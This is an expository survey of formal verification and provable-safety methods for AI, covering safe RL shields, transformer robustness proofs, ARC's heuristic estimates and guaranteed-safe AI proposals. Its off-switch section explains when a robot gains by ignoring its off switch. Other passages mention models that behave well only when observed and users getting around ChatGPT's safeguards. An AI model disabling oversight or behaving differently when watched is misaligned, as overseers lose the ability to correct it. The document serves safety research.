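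Another approach is to prove that a whole set of actions is safe and let the agent learn which of them to choose. André Platzer's grant from the Future of Life Institute helped to fund work of this kind. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used differential dynamic logic, which describes both a computer's decisions and the physical motion between them. A typical theorem has this form:

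Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the machine moves. The prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

Their example was a car following another. Suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, and braking can reduce this speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing the gap. But if it first accelerates for one second, raising the closing speed to 12 metres per second, it uses 11 metres in that second and then needs another 14.4 to brake. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is at least 25.4 metres. A proof based on such reasoning covers every policy that chooses only permitted actions.

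A method called ModelPlex turns the theorem into two checks that run while the agent learns. The controller monitor checks that each action is one the proof permits. The model monitor checks that the car's observed motion fits the equations. As long as both checks succeed, every state the agent reaches is safe. If the motion doesn't fit the equations, the proof no longer applies and the agent may try any action.

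Fulton and Platzer trained agents for 100,000 steps, with and without the monitors, and ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. In a second test, they added a disturbance that had a 5% chance of shortening the gap by two units:

| Test | Agent | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
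| With disturbance | Monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbance | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the monitored car still lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. The proof covered only safety, so the agent had to learn to follow well, and it mostly failed.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network always chooses a permitted action, instead of monitoring it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach. The proof about the physical model covers unlimited time, so an open-loop verifier only has to check the network's output for each possible input. Katz and colleagues had suggested a similar combination for the ACAS Xu networks.

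### When reality stops fitting the model

A model monitor detects a mismatch only after it happens. If the car ahead brakes harder than the equations allow, the monitor flags this at the next check, when the following car may already be too close. Fulton and Platzer also assumed that the agent can observe the system's complete state, so their proof does not cover sensor errors.

One experiment rewarded the agent for returning to situations that the model describes. With a 50% chance of a disturbance, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave the agent several verified models and let it reject those that its observations contradicted. One of the models has to be right, but the designers don't need to know in advance which one.

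An agent can also learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds an approximate model during training and computes a shield from it. This reduces the number of accidents, but the shield cannot reliably prevent kinds of accidents that the model does not yet include.

Bounds on the model's error make a stronger guarantee possible. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses proofs that hold for a range of values of an unknown quantity. For example, a shield for a train could first assume that the brakes are weak and make the train slow down early, then let it brake later as measurements narrow the range. Because the measurements contain errors, the guarantee is probabilistic and depends on correct assumptions about how large those errors can be.

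## Why many alignment researchers turned to other methods, 2016 to 2022

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, do what people want. The 2015 research priorities included verification, but it later lost its prominent place in research agendas, and by 2022 alignment researchers mostly trained, tested and inspected neural networks. Few of them had given up verification, because most had never worked on it.

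### Who left, who stayed and who had never started

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five practical problems in building learning systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. They listed verification as one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking (when an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend), not as one of the five problems. They thought that verifying or testing parts of a system was "likely to be valuable", and that a highly reliable core agent might keep the rest of the system in check. They admired the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance, but wrote, without explaining why, that formal verification was "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. Paul Christiano, one of the six co-authors, had support from the same Future of Life Institute programme that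 funded Platzer's prover.

A month later, three Berkeley researchers drew the opposite conclusion from similar difficulties. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) pointed out that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and that all three are hard to supply for AI. They proposed a research programme to address these difficulties. They also defined formal verification broadly enough to include simulations that search for violations of a formal specification.

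DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group did this work. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's three methods as adversarial testing, training networks to meet specifications, and formal verification. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours noted that other DeepMind researchers were meanwhile studying agents' incentives, side effects and models of reward. The verification team was still active in 2021, when a talk listed by Los Alamos National Laboratory presented its work.

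That same year, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a successor to the 2016 list of problems that shares two of its authors. In discussing robustness, they devote one sentence to proof, asking for better certificates that a network resists attack.

MIRI comes closest to having left for other methods. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI's Nate Soares announced that its researchers were building software to test their ideas about alignment, much of it in Haskell. They were alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. The new work could also use good engineers from many backgrounds, while the old work needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The theoretical research on agents continued, and Soares mentioned a solution to the original tiling agents problem, with a paper to follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually".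 *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI later moved away from the theoretical work, having become "increasingly pessimistic" that it would produce significant results in time.

Even so, most of what MIRI left was not program verification. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected four justifications for its research on agents:

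- It has useful side effects for AI safety.
- It makes people less confused about what an agent is. MIRI's comparison was with trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.
- It could lead to a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
- It could lead to a theory precise enough to predict the behaviour of any agent, including one that nobody designed to be understood.

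None of these requires a proof about a particular piece of code, although the third would make such a proof easier. Kumar and Fallenstein's work in HOL4 was an exception.

### Nobody can write down "beneficial"

The most common objection was that nobody can state formally what a good AI system does. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already conceded this in 2015, so researchers did not turn away because they had just discovered it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the problem to legislation, which can run to stacks of pages and still need people to interpret its spirit. "Honest" is no easier to define than "beneficial", because a verifier would need a formal account of what the system believes and of what a reader will take its words to mean.

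Seshia and his colleagues agreed that it might be impossible to specify a network that recognises pedestrians, but thought engineers could specify the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This approach suits cars because distance is a physical quantity. It helps much less with an assistant that gives advice, because the whole system is as hard to specify as the network inside it.

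Christiano tried a different answer in an essay of February 2018 on how AI systems behave in the worst case. He wanted to rule out only catastrophic failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to doing harm, and he listed verification as one of three approaches, with adversarial training and looking inside the model. Specification seemed at first an "unfixable deal-breaker", but he saw three ways around it:

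1. Train a slow, careful model of a human overseer and use it as the specification. The proof would show that a fast model never does anything the slow one would call catastrophic.
2. Build the overseer in stages, each out of many calls to the previous one. If people can trust the first stage, perhaps because it handles only a narrow range of questions, they can use verification to carry that trust upwards.
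3. Do without a specification, and let an imaginary attacker choose from more than the real inputs. If even this attacker cannot cause a catastrophe, no real input can. Bound propagation uses a similar trick when it allows combinations of values that no input would produce.

Christiano considered none of these methods satisfactory alone. A critic replied that verifiers usually assume they can consult the specification quickly and without limit, while consulting a human overseer, or a model of one, takes substantial time or computation. Guaranteeing a property might therefore require orders of magnitude more consultations than training did. Christiano thought this depended on the property. If almost any network could be adjusted slightly to satisfy it, and the task itself used most of the network's capacity, verification might require few additional resources. As the critic acknowledged, hardly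 anyone had studied such cases.

### Large networks without parts

The 2015 priorities had relied on agents built from separate modules, so that engineers could combine the guarantees for each module. The capable systems that followed were large trained networks. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that such networks have "neither modularity nor encapsulation", which makes it hard to trace an error to its cause. They expected methods from software safety not to carry over.

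This form of the argument was possible only in hindsight. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues said only that no theory yet existed for combining learned and ordinary components. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still thought the field would probably return within a decade to modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw data. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example and admitted that many people disagreed. By the end of 2026 this had not happened, and the most capable systems were still large trained networks.

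Formal methods can be applied to a network that has no separate modules. Bound propagation treats the network as plain arithmetic, and shielding works regardless of how the network makes its choices. The size of networks was a more serious obstacle than their lack of modules. Kohli and his colleagues wrote in 2019 that models might contain hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than verifiers could generally handle at the time. They proposed training networks to be easier to verify, and hoped that AI would eventually help design the verifiers.

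Another argument for delaying verification was that networks were so easy to break that tests were enough to expose their flaws. Proof would become necessary only once defences improved. Two security researchers wrote in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), published by cleverhans, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The DeepMind group improved on random testing by searching for worst cases, which found in minutes failures that random tests would have taken days to uncover or missed entirely. The search showed that agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average failed completely on some very simple ones.

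### Learning wishes instead of writing them

From 2017, researchers increasingly trained AI systems on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare two attempts at a task, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The system is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. This is appealing when a goal is hard to specify, because a person who cannot define a good summary can often tell which of two is better. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that a cleaning robot could learn which easy-to-check signals, such as visible dirt, predict how satisfied people would be after inspecting the room carefully.

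But the reward model is a neural network that makes errors, and training a system to score well on it rewards the system for exploiting those errors. Feedback also covers only behaviour that people have seen or that the reward model judges correctly, so it does not guarantee how the system will behave in rare situations.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still lists formal verification among five ways to establish trust in agents trained from human feedback, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. The view that human feedback displaced proof is therefore a later interpretation. It is plausible, because human feedback gave people who wanted to work on aligning AI with human wishes something they could try immediately.

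To reduce rare failures, many researchers preferred adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for a network's mistakes and the network is trained on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to train a classifier this way to filter descriptions of injuries out of a language model's text. A software tool helped people find the classifier's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later sought a method between testing and proof. Its plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

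### From outputs to the world

A proof about a network's outputs does not show what happens after someone acts on them. Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could even list every relevant variable for a car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers can assume that the environment might do almost anything, as the seL4 proof did with user programs, but the verifier will then report so many impossible accidents that its results are useless.

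Seshia and his colleagues proposed that a self-driving car should work out which assumptions would be enough to guarantee its safety and continually check that they hold, so that it could warn a human driver when one fails. They had managed to extract suitable assumptions only in simple cases. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor is a related idea.

Robustness proofs cover only small changes to an input, which leaves out many realistic attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that someone writing malicious software does not need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. MIRI's researchers thought that even major progress on robustness would not be enough, because an advanced system built like those of 2018 would still be too opaque to align. They looked for a replacement for the standard training method, though they did not expect the replacement to handle tasks such as recognizing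 cats in pictures any time soon.

### Advice for people considering a career

After a careers organisation suggested in 2020 that expertise in formal verification might help with AI safety, Quinn Dougherty, who had used the proof assistant Coq, assessed the idea in 2021. Dougherty distinguished three possibilities:

- **Formally specifiable safety:** someone will eventually define safe AI mathematically, in a form that a computer can use.
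- **Informally specifiable safety:** someone will define it in mathematics or philosophy, but no usable computer version will follow. Dougherty thought the obstacle might be cost instead of impossibility, which would have the same effect in practice.
- **Nonspecifiable safety:** nobody will ever write down an adequate definition.

Verification tools can establish safety only in the first case. Dougherty warned that even then, a proof can create false confidence if the specification omits something dangerous.

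Dougherty also imagined the first case coming true too late. Researchers solve alignment in 2035 with a new training method, and companies rush out careless versions of it. In 2043 someone publishes a formal specification and a way to certify products against it, but the careless versions are already everywhere and nobody acts on the paper. A verification expert could prevent this only if theorists find the solution, companies fail to implement it rigorously by themselves, and the expert can change what the companies do. Dougherty doubted the last condition most, because programmers seldom adopt a tool just for its rigor. Tony Hoare, after whom Hoare triples are named, had admitted in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve.

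Dougherty's personal estimate was a probability of two thirds to three quarters that such a career would not help prevent an AI catastrophe. Dougherty saw more promise in proofs about parts of large systems, such as a proof that a city's traffic lights never all turn green at once, and in people who could combine verification with policy, in case regulators began to demand certificates.

### What Russell means by "provably beneficial"

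Stuart Russell continued to speak of proof, but he had little faith in provable restrictions on a superintelligent machine. He compared devising them to writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent tax evaders. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes his alternative, a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices.

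He and his colleagues expressed this as a game, now called an assistance game, between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The best-known result concerns the off switch. Let U be the value to the person of something the robot is considering. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person stops it exactly when U is negative, then:

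E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The expected value is 2 for acting at once, 0 for switching off, and 6 for waiting. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

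The result depends on the person's judgment. In this example, if the person makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences. A machine that assumed otherwise might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that they wanted to lose. He describes the assumptions behind the theorems as "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

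The theorems are about a design, and show that a robot which solves the game benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average, if its initial beliefs about human preferences meet certain conditions. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell says that machines are guaranteed to benefit us if they solve the formal problem. Leroy's theorem about CompCert, by contrast, covers the translation that the compiler's verified code actually performs. To get that kind of guarantee for a robot, engineers would have to prove that its program solves the game, at least approximately, and that its initial beliefs do not exclude what the person really wants. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* sketches the theorem he would eventually like to prove about such a machine, but leaves the components, the learning algorithms and several of the conditions to be filled in.

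## Proofs about language models, 2020 to 2026

Russell's theorems describe a machine that nobody has built. Most AI systems people now talk to are language models, and the proofs about those cover far narrower properties. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose central operation, attention, combines information from different tokens.

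### Why transformers are harder to bound

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

qᵢ·kⱼ is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and d is the length of each list. The formula for the weights is called softmax.

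Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies only by fixed parameters. Suppose a query q and a key k are single numbers that both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product, x², is never negative, but bounding q and k separately proves only that it is at least −1. Softmax then takes exponentials and divides by their sum, and the last step multiplies the resulting weights by values that also depend on the input. Many transformers also normalise each layer, which involves another division.

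Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first robustness verifier for such networks. It extends bound propagation by enclosing each product between two planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, for example:

−q − k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ q − k + 1

Text causes a further problem, because a word cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can. But a transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Shi and colleagues proved that a model's verdict on a review, positive or negative, stays the same if one word's embedding moves by up to a certain distance. They trained their own small models and left part of the division out of the normalisation, which tightened the bounds and hardly affected accuracy. These are averages for ten Yelp reviews:

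| Layers | Distance proved safe | Distance proved with interval bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.00031 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.0000000007 | 1.090 |

For a one-layer model, the proofs reach about half as far as any proof could, and for a three-layer model, 7% as far. Large language models have dozens of layers. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a language model widely used at the time, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

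The proved region also only loosely matches what people care about. Most points in it correspond to no word, and a synonym may lie outside it. If an attacker can replace only one word, no proof is needed because a computer can try every variant. For a 32-word review and a 30,000-word vocabulary, there are about a million variants with one replacement and about 450 billion with two.

Later work improved the bounds without changing the scale much. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, calculated exact robustness for small transformers that warn drivers when they leave their lane, after replacing softmax with a function that is easier to analyse. The transformers were not always more robust than ordinary networks. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that a second plane, q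 + k − 1, also lies below the product in the example above. The larger of the two planes is a better bound than either, and it equals:

−q − k − 1 + ReLU(2q + 2k)

This lets a verifier apply existing methods for ReLU units, including adjustable slopes. It gave tighter results than the 2020 method on most of 1,400 tests with ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Even so, Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is at "a very early stage". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful forecast that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, but notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of changes in meaning.

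### Verifying only the last step

The competition's chatbot classifiers, which Kaulen and colleagues list as safeNLP, avoid this difficulty because the verifier does not have to analyze the language model that produces their inputs.

Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier is right everywhere in a box around several versions of "Are you a robot?" The theorem applies to a new version typed by a user only if the language model maps it to a point inside the box. Developers can check this for any one sentence by running the model, but to prove it for every rewording they would have to bound the transformer's outputs and define what counts as a rewording. A larger box would catch more sentences but would be more likely to contain a point that the classifier gets wrong.

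### Turning an explanation into a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its parameters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to prove how accurate a transformer is over all its inputs, rather than that it is stable near one of them.

They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each model copies to its output the number that receives the most attention, and raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

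Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any transformer of this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on a particular model's parameters. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation. The longest proof involves running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million.

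A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. If the model gets a certain set of simpler inputs right, it must also get the original input right. Each simpler input has the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most one other number from it. This leaves far fewer cases to check. The shortest proofs also use the explanation of how the model works. They keep the parts that the explanation covers and assume the worst possible value for everything else.

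| Proof | Growth with the number of possible tokens, v | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | v⁵ | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs | v³ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation | v² | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without averaging | v² | 2 million | 34.9% |

Averaging is a trick for bounding the sum of two parts of the model more tightly. Suppose one part contributes y to a score, where y can be anything from 0 to 63, and another contributes −y plus an error between −1 and 1. The total is never below −1, but adding the worst cases of each part, 0 and −64, gives a bound of only −64. Moving the average of the second part, −y, into the first cancels y and leaves only the error, so the bound becomes −1.

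The team tried 102 proof strategies. Some of the cruder ones proved only that accuracy was at least 0.0003%. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were usually tighter for models that the explanation fitted better, so the bound can also be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025.

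Compounding errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. The attention scores come from a product of several tables of parameters, each of which follows a simple pattern with small deviations. These deviations actually stay small when the tables are multiplied. But multiplying the tables out would make the proof too long, so a short proof has to bound the error as if the deviations combined in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound is orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones.

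### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, had been working on this alternative. It calls its estimates heuristic arguments. Like proofs, they start from the network's parameters, but they fill gaps with plausible assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they would not be.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. Without assuming independence, one can conclude only that the probability is at most one in a million, because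 the conditions might always occur together. The heuristic estimate, which assumes independence, is a trillion times lower and could be too low by that factor if the assumption is false.

ARC does not allow its estimators to assume that a model behaves on untested inputs as it did on tested ones, since training may have produced a model that behaves well only when observed. It uses random sampling as the benchmark. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time when given a short enough explanation of the particular network.

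The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) passed this test for plain networks with random parameters. It computes approximate statistics for each layer, such as averages and correlations, rather than the limits used in bound propagation, and uses them to estimate the statistics of the next layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues also proved that its advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, though the proof replaces ReLU with polynomials and applies only when the estimate has to be fairly precise.

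Networks with random parameters have not learned anything, so this is still a long way from language models. For trained networks, ARC had reported progress only on a two-layer case in which training changes just the second layer. It listed random transformers as an open problem. In 2026 it organised a contest to improve the method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

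One of ARC's researchers said in 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find a network's learned structure and feed it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Cryptography gives another reason for concern, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled in this way, analysing them after training would not reveal the structure, so ARC wants to record the structure as it appears during training.

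### Bounds for one prompt at a time

Statistical certificates work on the largest models because they only require running them. Suppose a developer gives a model the same prompt n times and sees no harmful answer. The standard Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit on the probability p of harm:

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

For 1,000 harmless answers and α = 0.01, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.53%, with 99% confidence. This means that the method gives a correct range at least 99% of the time, whereas a proof cannot fail because of an unlucky sample. The limit is also weak for a popular product, since a model that just meets it could give about 5,300 harmful answers in a million.

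In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to bound the probability of harm with certainty. A language model computes the probability of every token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole answer. If a search finds harmful answers whose probabilities add up to 0.1%, the probability of harm is at least 0.1%, however the search found them. Their program steers the model towards harmful answers to find them faster, then uses the unsteered model's probabilities for the bound. Because this gives only a lower bound, it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

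*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model gives an acceptable answer. Its verifier builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with 20%, the remaining 10% is still unclassified, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 80%. The bounds are sound whenever the search stops.

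They tested five models, up to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest language model with sound bounds of this kind. For each task they used 300 prompts, many of which included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if the answer had at least a 90% chance of passing an automatic check, and risky otherwise. These are the results for Llama 3.3:

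| Check on the answer | Proved safe | Proved risky | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No known insecure pattern in the code | 25 | 155 | 120 |
| No toxic language | 1 | 279 | 20 |

The strongest positive result for this model is therefore that, for 25 prompts, its code passes a list of security rules at least 90% of the time. Code that passes may still be insecure, and the separate neural network that classifies toxicity can be wrong.

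The size of the model mattered little because the prompt was fixed. The verifier ran the transformer and never had to bound attention over a set of inputs, the step that had limited Shi and colleagues to three layers. Wadhwa and colleagues had to return to statistics to make claims about prompts in general. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test gave each model a more than 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection.

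They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

The method is limited to short answers, at most 32 tokens in these tests. If a model had two equally likely ways to continue at every tenth token, a 500-token answer would have 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a million billion, and the verifier would have to examine most of them before its bounds became useful.

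## The return of provable safety proposals, 2023 to 2026

None of the proofs about language models limits what happens once someone acts on a model's answer. From 2023, several researchers proposed that an AI's output should take effect only if it comes with a proof that a simple program has checked. The AI itself would remain unverified. Two of these researchers, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had helped draft the 2015 research priorities.

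### Proofs that AI finds and a small program checks

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control AI more intelligent than people. No system, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. An AI may find proofs that no person could find, but people can still check them. The checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would have to understand only the checker and the specification, and would not need to trust the AI.

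They expected AI to take over the search for proofs soon. In 2022 a system from Meta had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and they thought machine learning was close to transforming theorem proving as it had transformed other fields from about 2014.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code from kernel extensions to everything that powerful computers run. A neural network first learns a task in the usual way. An AI then turns what the network has learned into ordinary code and writes a proof that the code meets its specification. Processors would run only code that came with such a proof. People would usually use this code instead of the neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro considered language models too messy to verify. They conceded that an AI might need roughly human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late, and hoped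 that interpretability tools would do this sooner.

They gave the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

To show that nothing weaker than proof would suffice, they appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they concluded that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This is correct for a fully described machine but has little practical force. A proof may have to check the states one by one, and a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, so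 a system can be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long to write down. Their more modest point, that an attacker looks for the rare cases testers missed, is stronger.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Eight months later Tegmark and Omohundro joined Russell and 14 others in a more general proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The group included Sanjit Seshia; Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex; and Christian Szegedy, who had helped discover adversarial examples. They thought tests could not give enough assurance for dangerous systems. ChatGPT had gone through months of testing, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

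They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

This is the theorem Russell, Dewey and Tegmark stated in 2015. The world model is the assumption φ, and the safety specification is the requirement ψ. A robustness proof needs no world model because it concerns only a network's inputs and outputs.

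Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
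| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI wrote and people audited part by part | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
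| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Search that also measures how much it has left unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

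"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier of at least level 8. But if the world model is only level 1, meaning a simulator that nobody understands, even a perfect proof shows only that the AI is safe inside that simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how model errors weaken a safety guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose an agent acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and about 7% for a month. A model error need not cause harm, so the real risk may be much lower than these figures imply, but the proof cannot establish that. They therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods and monitoring whether the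 world still fits the model, with a simpler backup system ready to take over.

### Which of the 2015 hopes returned

The provable safety proposals revived the hope for verified software and hardware in a stronger form, since processors would now enforce proofs as well as run correctly. They also revived the hope of combining guarantees about components. The world model would take the role of the general theory that was meant to link specifications to physical reality.

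The new proposals also differ from other hopes of 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had suggested proving that an agent acts correctly given what it knows, which would avoid the need to model its environment. The new proposals depend on such a model. The three had also wanted confidence that a learning agent would come to meet its criteria, whereas a verifier can now ignore the training and check the finished agent or each of its outputs. Self-modification plays hardly any part in the new proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write code and proofs but never the proof checker, and a fixed checker avoids most of the Löbian obstacle.

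The main new idea was to have AI do most of the work, including drafting the models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues also saw a diplomatic use, in which rivals who do not trust each other could check the same certificate, much as inspections have made nuclear treaties possible.

### What a proof about a DNA synthesiser would cover

Both papers discuss machines that make DNA to order. One of the easier goals they mention is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the specification could be:

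For every order s, if the machine makes s, then s matches no entry in L.

The world model only has to describe the machine. The machine's control program compares each order with L, and the proof shows that no path through the program reaches the synthesis step without that comparison. The proof resembles the packet filter proofs of 1996. It covers every possible order, including orders from an AI looking for a loophole.

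The proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from L, what customers do with the DNA they receive, or other machines that do not make this comparison. It also does not cover an owner who replaces the control program, unless the model includes tampering.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. This version does not use the list, and its world model has to represent how molecular structure relates to disease. The theorem has much the same form as before, but nearly all the difficulty is now in the world model.

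### Objections about modelling the physical world

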